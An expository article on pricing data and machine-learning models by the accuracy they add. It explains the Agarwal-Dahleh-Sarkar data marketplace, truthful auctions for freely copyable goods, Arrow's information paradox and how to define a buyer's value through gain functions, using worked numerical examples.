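# Pricing data and machine-learning models by the accuracy they add: a truthful market for goods that can be copied freely

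## How a market for prediction accuracy works

A market for prediction accuracy lets a firm buy better predictions without buying any data. The firm states what it wants to predict and how much an improvement would be worth to it. An intermediary trains a model on data from many sellers, gives the firm the model's predictions and charges for the accuracy they add. Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a design for such a market in 2018 and published it in 2019. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first two-sided marketplace for trading training data directly, meaning that many sellers and many buyers trade through one platform.

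Training data are the examples from which a model learns. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines them as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model that forecasts sales might learn from two years of weekly sales figures and counts of the people who walked into the shops each week. Test data are examples that were not used to train the model. They matter when money depends on accuracy, because a model can reproduce the weeks it learned from and still forecast new ones badly.

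Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages, for instance to a central office, and a rule set in advance turns those messages into an outcome. A sealed-bid auction for a painting is a mechanism in which the bids are the messages and the rule determines who gets the painting and at what price.

Only the bidder knows what the painting is worth to them. Economists call this a private value, and the Nobel teaching slides *2020 Economic Sciences Prize* (2020) add that private values are independent across bidders. People have reason to misstate these values. In an example from *Popular information*, the Nobel organisation's account of the 2007 prize, Erika might sell her piano to Peter at a price halfway between the values they announce. Erika does better by overstating her value and Peter by understating his,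 so some sales that would have suited both never happen. A mechanism is truthful when its rules make stating one's real value always a best choice.

### A logistics company, some shops and an operator

The designers' own example is a logistics company that wants better forecasts of demand. Dahleh (2020), in *Economics and Market Design for Data*, points out that such companies already know what a bad forecast costs them. One that misses by ten per cent, with too much or too little capacity, might lose $10,000 a week. That comes to about $1,000 for each percentage point, so the company can offer $1,000 for every point of improvement. The $1,000 is its value of accuracy, written μ, and nobody else knows it. The figure that the company actually declares is its bid, written b, which may or may not be the same. (Dahleh's slides count the improvement as a fall in over-supply, while the formal design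 counts it as prediction accuracy. The two agree only as far as a better forecast really does leave less capacity standing idle.)

The sellers are firms whose data happen to contain information about demand. Dahleh lists hypothetical sellers, including Macy's and Starbucks for live foot-traffic counts, Uber and Lyft for journeys near shopping districts, and Grubhub and Yelp for the kinds of food that are in fashion. Each seller offers one data series, which machine-learning practitioners call a feature. A shop cannot tell what its feature is worth to a logistics company it has never heard of, and neither can the company. Foot traffic may help a great deal in forecasting orders for winter coats but not at all in forecasting orders for lorry tyres.

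The marketplace operator stands between the buyers and the sellers. It holds the sellers' features, sets the price, trains the model, measures the improvement, collects the money and divides it. The sellers deliver their data without quoting a price and wait for payment.

Sellers could instead set their own prices. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each seller sets a price per record and buyers with fixed budgets choose among sellers. As in the market described here, buyers want data for the accuracy they add. The researchers prove that such a market may have no stable set of prices, because whatever prices are set, some seller can earn more by changing its own. They attribute this to the fact that selling data to one buyer leaves just as much for the next. A single operator with a single price avoids this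 competition between sellers, but it gives one intermediary a great deal to do.

### One round of trade

Buyers arrive one at a time, and the same sequence of steps repeats for each.

The operator sets a market price, p, before the logistics company arrives. Suppose it is $800 per percentage point of accuracy. This price covers all the sellers' data together, so the foot-traffic counts have no separate price. The operator must commit to p before seeing the bid, because if p depended on the bid, the company could lower the price by understating how much it values accuracy.

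The company then submits its bid of $1,000 and its prediction task, Y, which here is its record of weekly demand. According to Dahleh, a buyer also chooses the time-scale of the data, a learning algorithm from a ready-made list, and a gain function, G, which is the agreed measure of prediction quality. G runs from 0 to 1, so a percentage point is 0.01. Standard software libraries already contain suitable gain functions for most kinds of task.

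Next, the operator compares the bid with the market price to set the quality of the data. The company's $1,000 bid is above the $800 price, so the operator uses every feature unaltered. If another company bid $600, the operator would still train a model for it, but would first degrade the data slightly, for example by adding random noise to the numbers or blanking out some of the entries. The further a bid falls below the price, the more the operator degrades the data. A higher bid must never lead to lower accuracy.

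The operator trains the model on the features, whose quality depends on the bid, then makes predictions and scores them with the gain function. When the forecast is for future weeks, actual demand is not yet known, so any working version of the market would have to compute the score on test data, such as recent weeks of demand that the operator kept out of the training. If the gain is eight percentage points, at $1,000 a point it is worth $8,000 a week to the company.

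If the market price is $800 per point and the company's forecasts improve by eight points, it pays at most $6,400. It pays less if a bid below $800 would also have bought some accuracy. Bidding $900 or $5,000 would have led to the same forecasts and the same bill. The payment rule comes from the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions, and under it a buyer gains nothing by misstating what accuracy is worth to it.

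The operator divides the payment among the sellers according to how much each feature contributed to this forecast. If the foot-traffic counts contributed most, the shops get most of the money. A seller whose feature added nothing gets nothing, even if that feature was useful to the buyer before. Finally, the operator revises the market price for the next buyer. It calculates what other prices would have earned from the bid and task it has just seen, and becomes more likely to choose the ones that would have earned more.

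### Forecasts leave the market and data stay inside

The logistics company receives only a column of predicted demand, never the foot-traffic counts, and much of the design depends on this restriction.

Anyone who holds a data series can copy it at practically no cost. If a shop gave its foot-traffic counts to one customer, that customer could pass them on or undercut the shop by reselling them. Sellers who foresee this have good reason to keep valuable data to themselves. The company can copy its forecasts too, but a forecast of one firm's weekly demand is of little use to a firm with a different product. The counts behind the forecast could serve many other tasks, so the shop can go on earning from them.

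Keeping the data inside the market also prevents buyers from understating how much it improved their predictions. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) considers the alternative, in which buyers take the data away and run their own programs on it. A buyer could then report that the data had been of little value and pay accordingly, and the seller could not check. In the design of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, the operator trains the model and measures the improvement itself, so it does not need the buyer to report it.

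Real marketplaces use partial versions of the same idea. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) found that free samples were by far the most common way to show buyers what they would get. A few platforms, including Battlefin and Otonomo, offered a sandbox, a closed environment in which a buyer can work with the real data but cannot download or copy them. A sandbox protects the data during the trial, but the buyer may still purchase the data afterwards. Research has not settled on selling only predictions either. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (2026) keeps the central marketplace and a value per unit of accuracy that differs from buyer to buyer, but its buyers pay for datasets.

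Both sides have to trust the operator. The shops must trust it not to leak or resell their data, and the company must trust the score that determines its bill. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) points out that this design and two later ones that sell trained models all assume a trusted intermediary with access to the sellers' data or models, and it aims to remove the need for one. The objection seems fair. The 2019 design moves the copying problem from many buyers to one operator, which is easier to audit or bind by contract, but the design has no mathematical guarantee that the operator will be honest.

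### What the designers want from the market

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar lay down four properties.

- **Truthful bids.** Whatever its prediction task, a buyer should do best by bidding exactly what accuracy is worth to it.
- **Revenue close to the best fixed price.** As more and more buyers pass through, the average revenue lost by comparison with the best single price chosen in hindsight (the regret) should shrink towards zero, without any assumption about what kind of buyers turn up.
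- **Fair division.** Each seller's share should reflect its average marginal contribution to the forecast, and a seller should gain nothing by offering copies of its own data under other names.
- **Feasible computation.** The work needed for each buyer should grow only moderately with the number of sellers and not at all with the number of buyers already served.

The fourth shapes much of the design. Features can overlap. Two shops on the same street may have nearly identical counts, so the value of one shop's data depends on whether the other's is already in the model. In principle, the operator would have to examine every combination, and 50 sellers produce more than a thousand trillion. The designers want to match buyers with data within minutes, so they treat the sellers' data as one body of information whose quality the operator can raise or lower. This is also why there is one market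 price instead of one per seller.

The market's revenue is compared with what the best single price in hindsight would have earned, which can be far less than an operator might earn by charging separately for each feature.

### What the design leaves out

The designers state several simplifications openly, and some of them are large.

In this market, each buyer comes once and considers only the current round. A real logistics company needs a forecast every week and would notice that today's bids influence tomorrow's price. It might then bid low for a while, accepting some poorer forecasts, to bring the price down. The guarantee of honest bidding covers only a single round, so it does not rule out this strategy.

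The model assumes that sellers bear no costs. They already have their data, lose no privacy by sharing them, and decide only how many copies to offer. This may be close enough for shops with door counters already in place, but it poorly describes a firm that has to pay for a survey or whose data would reveal its own trade to the operator. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) considers sellers who pay to collect data and may collect too little, or invent some, to increase their profit. The paper criticizes most earlier work on data marketplaces for assuming that sellers report honestly.

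In this design, truthfulness refers only to the bid. The designers assume that buyers also describe their task honestly and do not tamper with Y, but the payment rule does not protect against tampering, and a buyer could have a motive for it. If the company scrambled part of its demand record before handing it over, the measured gain would fall and so would its bill, while the forecasts might remain good enough to use. Whether the company came out ahead would depend on how much the scrambling damaged the model.

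The model assumes that buyers do not compete with one another, so a forecast is worth the same to the logistics company whether or not its rivals have one just as good. This is often false. The designers give the example of a hedge fund that would pay extra to be the only one with a particularly predictive dataset. Data is cheap to copy and sell again, but selling it to a rival makes it worth less to the fund. Two of the three designers, Agarwal and Dahleh, later studied this problem with other co-authors. *Towards data auctions with externalities* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2024) shows that the seller's maximum revenue rises when firms can pay to keep data from going to others.

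## Why ordinary auctions fail for data

Auctions are a common way to sell something when only the buyers know what it is worth to them. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives two reasons why shops could not successfully auction their foot-traffic counts directly to logistics companies, without an operator to train models and score forecasts. Sellers can copy data for free, so there is no scarcity to set a price. Buyers cannot tell how much a dataset will help with their own prediction task until they have used it, so they do not know what to bid.

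Free copying and buyers' uncertainty about what they are buying are separate difficulties. A downloadable film costs nothing to copy, but anyone who has watched the trailer has some idea of what the film is worth to them. Researchers have made a lot of progress on selling such goods. It is harder to sell to buyers who do not know what they are bidding on.

### Second-price auctions and unlimited copies

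In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three firms value a dataset at $10,000, $8,000 and $3,000 and bid those amounts. If the seller offers one copy, the first firm wins it and pays the seller $8,000.

None of the firms could have done better with a different bid, because a bid determines whether a firm wins but not what it pays. If the first firm bid 7, the second would win, and the first would miss the chance to pay 8 for something worth 10. If the second firm bid 11, it would win but pay 10 for something worth 8. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues prove in *Competitive Auctions* that a deterministic auction (one with no randomness) is truthful exactly when each bidder's price depends only on the other bids.

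However, the seller can copy the dataset, and two of the firms would pay 8 for it. In a Vickrey auction of several copies, each winner pays the highest losing bid. If the seller offers two copies, the first and second firms buy them at 3 each, so the seller earns 6, less than it would from a single copy. If it offers three, every firm wins, so there is no losing bid and the seller earns nothing.

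The computer scientist Aaron Roth explains the general reason in his lecture notes *Profit Maximization, Digital Goods, and the Random Sampling Auction* (2017). The standard truthful auction for getting goods to the people who value them most charges each winner for the value the other bidders lose because that winner took part. When there are enough copies for everyone, the other bidders lose nothing, so the winners pay nothing. To earn anything, the seller has to limit the supply artificially.

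In the example, the seller would earn much more by posting a price of 8. The first two firms would buy, for a total of 16, whereas a price of 10 would earn 10 and a price of 3 would earn 9. Auctioning a limited number of copies would earn at most half as much as the posted price of 8, by selling only one copy. But the seller has to know to choose 8, and an auction with a copy for everyone does not reveal that price. Production costs don't help the seller find it either. Cong, Luo and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* that strong competition tends to bring prices into line with the cost of one more unit, which for data is almost zero.

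Limiting the number of copies does make sense when the buyers are rivals and, like the hedge fund, want the data to themselves. If the first two firms would each pay 10 for exclusive access but only 4 for shared access, the seller should sell one copy.

### Setting a price from other people's bids

Goldberg, Hartline and their co-authors studied how to sell goods in unlimited supply, such as pay-per-view television and audio files, when the seller knows nothing about demand. One idea is to collect all the bids, find the single price that would earn the most, and charge it to everyone who bid at least that much. If three firms bid 10, 8 and 3 for a dataset, that price is 8. But the firm that values the dataset at 8 could bid 6 instead. The best price would then appear to be 6, which earns 12 from two buyers, and the firm would save 2.

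The seller can remove this temptation by calculating each bidder's price from everyone else's bids, which makes the auction truthful but can leave the seller with very little revenue. In an example from Roth, 90 people value a good at 1 and ten people value it at 10, so a single price of either 1 or 10 would earn 100. For someone who bid 10, the other bids are 90 ones and nine tens, and the best price for those is 1. For someone who bid 1, the other bids are 89 ones and ten tens, and the best price is 10. The ten people who bid 10 get the good for 1 each, the other 90 face a price they will not pay, and the seller earns 10 instead of 100. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every deterministic auction that treats all bidders alike can fail badly in this way.

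Their solution is to split the bidders into two groups by tossing a coin for each one. The seller finds the single price that would earn the most from each group's bids, then offers that price to the other group. Nobody's bid affects their own price, and each group's bids serve as an estimate of demand in the other. If all bids lie within a fixed range, the revenue approaches that of the best single price as the number of bidders grows.

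The guarantee is weaker in small or lopsided markets, as a variant of the auction shows most easily. In this variant, the seller calculates the most that a single price could earn from each group of bidders, then tries to raise that amount from the other group. To raise 12 from bids of 10, 8 and 3, for example, the seller first asks all three bidders for 4 each. The bidder who offered 3 drops out, so the other two pay 6 each.

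Suppose the best single price for the whole market would sell to k bidders, where k is at least two. The coin tosses split these bidders between the two groups, and on average the group with fewer of them has at least a quarter. Each group could raise at least the best price multiplied by the number of these bidders it contains, and the group facing the lower of the two targets can always meet it. The seller therefore earns, on average, at least a quarter of what the best single price would have earned. Researchers use the best single price that sells to at least two people as the benchmark because no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of what one exceptionally high bidder would pay.

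*On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan, 2013) shows that the original coin-toss auction always earns at least 1/4.68 of the benchmark, and at least a quarter when six or more bids reach the best price. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can guarantee more than 1/2.42 of the benchmark. *Optimal Competitive Auctions* (2014) shows that an auction can reach this limit. However, *Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the calculations grow so quickly with the number of bidders that a seller may prefer a simpler method.

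These guarantees are for a seller who knows nothing, but few sellers know nothing. Prasad, Sun and their co-authors study a seller who has a prediction of the best single price, for example from past sales. The prediction might be wrong, and overestimates can lose more revenue because a price just above the highest value brings in no sales, while a price slightly too low still brings in many. Their auction posts the predicted price with a probability α that the seller chooses, and otherwise runs the best auction for a seller who knows nothing.

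The seller earns at least a share α of the best possible single-price revenue when the prediction is right, and at least (1 − α)/2.42 of the two-buyer benchmark when it is wrong. If α is one half, these shares are 50 per cent and about 21 per cent. Prasad and colleagues prove that, across markets of every size, no truthful auction using such a prediction can improve one guarantee without weakening the other. They also show that the number of past markets needed to learn a good price grows only with the logarithm of the number of bidders.

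Free copying therefore rules out the second-price auction but not truthful selling. In the data market of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, as in the coin-toss auctions, the market price does not depend on the buyer's own bid, and the benchmark is the best single price. However, the coin-toss auctions need all the bids at once, whereas buyers in the data market arrive one at a time.

A more serious problem is that all these auctions rely on the assumption that bidders know what the good is worth to them. That is reasonable for films or music. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (Pei, 2020) describes how datasets differ. People watch a film whole and on its own, while buyers of data combine many records, often from several sources, and process them by computer. A single customer's purchase record may be useless to a retailer that would pay well for a large collection of them.

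### Arrow's information paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". This is now known as Arrow's information paradox. A dealer can let a buyer test-drive a car and still have the car to sell, but if a shop hands over its foot-traffic counts to prove that they predict demand, the buyer no longer needs to pay for them.

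Arrow saw that the problem would disappear if sellers could disclose their information and still control how others used it, but he doubted that the law could ever give them enough control. Using information in production tends to reveal some of it, and employees take what they know to other firms. Control is even harder when buyers can copy the information freely and resell it.

Arrow suggested that buyers who cannot inspect a dataset might judge its value by what similar information has been worth on average. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how this could destroy a market. Suppose three datasets are worth 10, 6 and 2 to buyers who cannot tell them apart. Buyers offer the average, 6, so the seller of the best dataset leaves. The average falls to 4, the next seller leaves, and only the worst dataset remains. Economists call this a market for lemons.

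I expect the collapse to be less complete for data that already exist. Unlike a dealer who sells a good car too cheaply, a shop that sells its counts too cheaply still has them, so it may prefer a poor price to none. The danger is greater for data that someone would have to pay to collect.

*Try Before You Buy* (Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2020), a survey of more than 75 data marketplaces, found that in almost all of them, buyers had to decide from a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. A few also let buyers make their own offers, but those buyers knew no more about how useful the data would be to them. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* reports that the paradox often deters trade. The problem seems hardest for general-purpose marketplaces and those that sell data for machine learning, because their data are so varied.

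### Advertisers and forecasters have an easier time

A history of results helps bidders value online advertising space. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pharmaceutical company bidding to appear beside searches for the word "cancer". The company has records of how often people making such searches clicked on its advertisements, so it can estimate what another appearance is worth. The space is also scarce, because only one advertisement can fill it at any moment for a given user. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the website can therefore sell the space to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid without having to discover a price.

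Even in advertising, where space is scarce, the second-highest bid is not always a good enough price. Prasad and colleagues cite a large field experiment on Yahoo's search auctions in which reserve prices, the minimum prices a seller will accept, increased revenue substantially when they were based on past bids. A more convincing difference between advertising and data is what bidders know. A click history for one search term is useful the next time the term comes up, but a dataset's success in helping a hedge fund predict a share price is very little evidence of whether it will help a logistics company forecast orders.

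Prediction markets pay for results, so nobody has to judge beforehand how good the experts are. In the kind the designers consider, experts state how likely they think each possible outcome is. Once the outcome is known, the market pays them by a formula under which honest probabilities do best. A data market can likewise charge for measured accuracy, but it cannot leave sellers to choose the questions. Experts can stick to subjects they understand, but a shop cannot tell whose demand its counts might help to predict, so somebody with access to both the data and the task has to match them.

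### Overlapping datasets

Even a buyer who knew exactly what each dataset was worth on its own would have trouble bidding for several at once. Suppose two sellers offer identical foot-traffic counts, and either set would save a logistics company $8,000. Once the company has one, the other is worth nothing to it. If it bids $8,000 for each in separate auctions, it may win both and pay twice for the same information, but if it lowers both bids, it may win neither. Agarwal and colleagues use a pair of identical datasets to describe a related problem for sellers. If each seller were paid only for the accuracy the forecast would lose without its data, both would get nothing, even if the data were very useful.

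Datasets can also be more useful together than apart. Foot-traffic counts and a calendar of local sales might each be of little use alone but forecast demand well together. In principle, a buyer could bid for combinations of datasets, but it would have to value each of a vast number of combinations without having seen any of the data.

Azcoitia and Laoutaris show that buyers can often manage with much less information. In their *Try Before You Buy* method, datasets have fixed prices, and the marketplace tells the buyer how accurate its model would be with each dataset on its own. The buyer starts with the most profitable dataset and keeps buying as long as the expected improvement justifies the price, allowing for some risk. In simulations and a test on predicting taxi demand, the method came close to the best possible purchases when each further dataset added less than the one before. It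 did less well when datasets were more valuable in combination.

This simple version would not reliably catch the identical counts, because it estimates the next dataset's value from the accuracy that dataset gives on its own and from how much the last purchase helped. An assisted version would catch them, because after every purchase the marketplace tests each remaining dataset together with the data the buyer already owns. It would then report that the second set of counts adds nothing. For ten datasets this takes at most 55 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,023.

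So overlap does not rule out buying datasets separately. But the method requires somebody to run the buyer's model on data that the buyer cannot yet see, for instance in a sandbox, and that is already a good part of the job that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar give to their operator.

### Free samples and track records

Sellers could also let buyers see some of the data for free. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) studies when sellers would want to do this. In its model, a buyer wants to estimate an unknown quantity using measurements from sellers who differ in precision. Before the buyer arrives, each seller commits to giving away a certain number of measurements. The buyer judges each seller's precision from the spread of its free sample, then buys from the seller with the best combination of precision and cost.

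Sellers may have good reason not to offer samples of their data. If a sample shows that the data are noisy, the seller will probably lose the sale. If it shows that they are precise, the seller is more likely to be chosen, but the buyer will need fewer measurements and so buy less. However many sellers there are, there can be a stable outcome in which nobody offers a sample if bad data are sufficiently worse than good data. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that for any given difference in quality, all sellers offer the largest sample allowed once enough of them compete.

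The model assumes that sellers cannot choose their best measurements for the sample and that buyers use samples only to judge quality. It also makes quality simpler than it is in a market for predictions, since all the sellers measure the same thing and differ only in cost and noise. A week of foot-traffic counts might show that a shop's door counter works, but not that the counts predict orders for winter coats. The logistics company would have to compare the counts with its own demand over many weeks to find that out, and a sample that long might be most of the data it wanted to buy.

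The buyer could also check quality after the sale. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction in which sellers state a price and a quality level, and the buyer tests the data it receives against the stated quality. This discourages exaggeration, but the buyer then has the data, so the seller still depends on a contract to prevent copying.

Some buyers already know what they are getting. A company that has used the same shop's counts for a year to forecast demand for the same product has a track record much like an advertiser's and could sensibly bid for next month's counts. The designers' argument applies much better to new tasks and unfamiliar data than to renewals. Prices can also help buyers choose. In the simulations by Azcoitia and Laoutaris, trying data first had less of an advantage when prices reflected what the datasets were worth to the buyer.

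Azcoitia and Laoutaris also separate how much a dataset will improve a buyer's accuracy from how much money the improvement will bring in. They consider the money easier to estimate, since most companies can look up, for example, how better recommendations affected their past sales. Such a company could bid for accuracy without knowing anything about the data.

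## Defining a buyer's value as gain in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues define a buyer's value by the quality of the predictions it receives, so the buyer needs to know only what its own errors cost:

value = μ · G(Y, Ŷ)

Y is the buyer's prediction task, such as weekly demand, and Ŷ is the list of predictions from the operator's model. The gain function G scores the predictions against the true figures, and μ, the value of accuracy, converts the score into money. For a logistics company that values a percentage point of accuracy at $1,000, μ is $100,000, because one unit of G is 100 percentage points.

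The formula doesn't include the datasets themselves, so two collections of features that lead to equally good forecasts are worth the same to the buyer, whoever supplied them. A buyer who valued data directly would need a value for each of the 2^M bundles that M sellers can make. Here the buyer states only how much a unit of accuracy is worth to it, and the operator measures the gain in accuracy by training a model. Myerson's payment rule also depends on this simplification, because the rule is designed for buyers whose private information is a single number.

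In return, the designers have to assume that value rises linearly with the score, so an improvement from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth as much to the buyer as one from 0.98 to 0.99.

### Two gain functions

When the task is to predict a quantity, which statisticians call regression, Agarwal and colleagues suggest this gain function:

G = 1 − RMSE / (highest true value − lowest true value)

To calculate the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the operator squares each week's error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose demand ranges from 200 to 1,200 orders a week, and a forecast misses by 60 orders in each of four weeks. The RMSE is 60, or 6 per cent of the range, so G is 0.94. If the forecast instead missed by 20 orders in three of the weeks and by 180 in the fourth, the errors would still add up to 240 orders, but the RMSE would rise to about 92 and G would fall to about 0.91, because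 squaring gives large errors more weight.

When the task is to sort cases into classes, such as busy and quiet weeks, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. But if the two classes are equally common, tossing a coin gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, and nobody should pay for that. The designers therefore rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1:

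G = max(0, accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

The published formula omits the subtraction, evidently a misprint, since a coin toss would then score 1 and perfect prediction 2. An accuracy of 75 per cent becomes a gain of 0.5, and 90 per cent becomes 0.8. Each point of accuracy equals two points of gain, so a buyer who would pay $1,000 for a point of accuracy should bid $500 for a point of gain.

The zero point needs the same care in other tasks. If nine weeks in ten are busy, a model that always predicts "busy" is right 90 per cent of the time, so the scale should start at 90 per cent. The regression formula also sets its zero point too low, and the designers do not correct this. If demand is spread evenly over its range, forecasting the midpoint every week gives an RMSE of about 29 per cent of the range, which scores 0.71 without using any data.

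### Accuracy the buyer already had

Most companies that would use such a market already have their own forecasts. Suppose the logistics company's forecasts score 0.84 and the market's score 0.92. The eight-point improvement is worth $8,000 a week, but μ · G comes to $92,000 because the formal definition doesn't subtract the accuracy the company already had. In the designers' informal example, the company offers $1,000 only for each point of improvement on the previous week.

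Whether the operator counts accuracy from zero or from the company's own 0.84 doesn't change what the company should bid, as long as it will use the market's forecasts, because its own accuracy is the same whatever it bids. But the choice strongly affects whether the company should buy at all. At a posted price of $800 a point, it would owe $6,400 if the operator counted from 0.84 but $73,600 if the operator counted from zero, and in the second case it would not buy. The market's actual payment rule is less severe, because it charges nothing for accuracy that a bid of zero would have bought. It would still charge for any accuracy between that level and the company's own.

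A low bidder receives forecasts made from degraded data, which might score only 0.80. A company whose own forecasts score 0.84 has no use for them, but under the formula they are worth $80,000 to it. Honest bidding is a best choice only for buyers whose value follows the formula, and this company would do better not to bid.

Other designs measure the gain from the accuracy the buyer could reach alone. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a market in which every participant both sells data and buys a model. Each pays a deposit in proportion to how far its own model falls short of perfect accuracy, then gets back the part for any improvement the market did not deliver. At $1,000 a percentage point, a hospital whose own model is 80 per cent accurate would deposit $20,000. If the market's model reached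 92 per cent, the hospital would get $8,000 back and so pay $12,000, apart from anything it earned from its own data.

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, likewise measure how much new data reduce error on held-out examples, compared with the buyer's standalone model. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* starts from the buyer's prior beliefs and measures the increase in precision (one divided by the variance of the buyer's estimate).

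When gain is measured from the accuracy a buyer already has, the buyer can also misreport that accuracy. If the logistics company claimed that its forecasts already scored 0.88, its measured gain would fall from eight points to four. Ohrimenko and colleagues avoid relying on such claims by having the market train the starting model on data the participant submits. A participant who holds back good data then appears to start from a lower accuracy and pays for a larger improvement. *Data Market Platforms* has buyers send the data they already own along with their task, so that they pay only for what the new data add.

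### Better predictions and better decisions

A forecast is useful to a company because it helps the company decide something, such as how many lorries to hire. Economists who study the sale of information start from the decision. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, give the standard definition:

value of information = best expected payoff with the information − best expected payoff without it

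Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin used this approach in 2018 to study how a seller should price information when buyers already hold different private beliefs. In a 2022 follow-up, *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?*, Bergemann, Cai and colleagues stress that information has value only if it changes the best action, so even a forecast much better than guessing can be worth nothing if it leaves that action unchanged.

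Suppose 140 of every 200 weeks are busy and 60 are quiet, and the logistics company must choose each week between a large fleet and a small one. It gains the same amount from every right choice. Without a forecast, it always hires the large fleet and is right in 140 weeks, or 70 per cent. Now suppose it receives a forecast that is right 65 per cent of the time in both busy and quiet weeks. The forecast is "quiet" in 49 of the busy weeks and 39 of the quiet ones. A busy week is therefore more likely even after a forecast of "quiet", so the company should still hire the large fleet.

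A forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts "quiet" in 28 busy weeks and 48 quiet ones. The company should now follow the forecast, which leads to the right choice in 160 weeks out of 200.

| Forecast is right | Gain over coin-tossing, G | Right decisions | Improvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 70% | none |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 10 points |
| 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 30 points |

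The two approaches can be reconciled for a buyer who earns one unit for the action that matches the state of the world and nothing otherwise. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) studies such a buyer, for whom the value of information equals the increase in the probability of choosing correctly. This is a gain in accuracy, provided that it is measured by comparing the choices the buyer would make from prior belief alone with those made after combining that belief with the forecast. A buyer who is already 70 per cent sure can gain at most 30 percentage points, and one who is 95 per cent sure can gain at most five.

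In real decisions, one kind of mistake often matters more than another. Bergemann and colleagues mention aggressive lenders, who grant a loan unless they learn something very bad about the applicant. Such lenders would pay for data that identify the worst risks, but not for data that separate good borrowers from excellent ones, even if the second kind of data raised overall accuracy more.

Decision value is the more accurate concept, but calculating it requires knowing the buyer's beliefs, the available actions and the payoff from each action in each state of the world. Agarwal and colleagues need only μ and a score.

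The buyer also pays at a different time. Bergemann and colleagues assume the price cannot depend on what turns out to be true or on what the buyer does, so the buyer pays beforehand for information it expects to be useful. In the market for accuracy, the buyer pays for the gain in accuracy after it has been measured.

### When a straight line does not fit

*Data Market Platforms* gives the example of a buyer who would pay nothing for a classifier that is less than 80 per cent accurate, $100 for one that reaches 80 per cent and $150 for one that exceeds 90 per cent. No single price per point fits this buyer. A price of $1.25 a point gives the correct $100 at 80 per cent, but it gives $75 instead of nothing at 60 per cent and $115 instead of $150 at 92 per cent. Wu and colleagues study an extreme case in which data have a fixed value if they are good enough for the task and no value otherwise.

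The last percentage point of accuracy can also be worth far more than the first. Suppose a warehouse uses a model to check parcels and can stop checking them by hand only when the model is right 99 per cent of the time. Improving the model from 98 to 99 per cent might save a whole shift of wages, while improving it from 70 to 71 would save nothing. Azcoitia and Laoutaris's purchasing method allows for this by accepting any function v(a) that converts an accuracy a into money, but in their simulations they set value equal to accuracy.

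Agarwal and colleagues reply that the gain function, G, can account for value that does not rise in a straight line with accuracy. For the buyer in the example, G could be 0 below 80 per cent accuracy, two-thirds from 80 to 90 per cent, and 1 above that, with μ equal to $150. The formula then gives the right value at every level of accuracy.

This works in theory, but the buyer now declares a whole curve, and the payment rule gives it a reason to be honest only about μ. A buyer who needed only 80 per cent accuracy could declare a gain function that stayed at zero until 99 per cent. If it bid above the market price and received predictions that were 95 per cent accurate, its measured gain would be zero and it would pay nothing. The operator therefore cannot let buyers choose their own curves freely. It might offer a short list of standard curves, though these would fit some buyers badly.

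The same difficulty arises when some errors cost more than others. The formula based on root-mean-square error treats a forecast 50 orders too high the same as one 50 orders too low. If an idle place on a lorry costs the company $10 and an order it cannot carry costs $30, the high forecast costs $500 and the low one $1,500. A gain function could weight shortages three times as heavily, or measure the saving in money, as researchers have tried in wind-power forecasting. But the ratio of the two costs is another figure only the company knows.

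### Different values for different groups

A buyer may value accuracy differently for different groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) adapts the market of Agarwal and colleagues to this case. The operator sets a separate price for each group, and a buyer submits one bid per group. If a bid meets the price for its group, the operator uses all the data about that group. Otherwise it uses none.

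An overall accuracy score would not work instead, because a buyer may value gains on some kinds of data more than on others. Suppose a firm transcribes speech in two languages, and 90 per cent of its recordings are in the more common one. It values an extra point of accuracy at $10,000 in the common language and $2,000 in the rare one. A point in the common language raises overall accuracy by 0.9 points, so the firm would have to bid $11,111 per overall point to value it correctly. A point in the rare language raises overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the correct bid would be $20,000. Any single bid would misstate the firm's value for at least one language.

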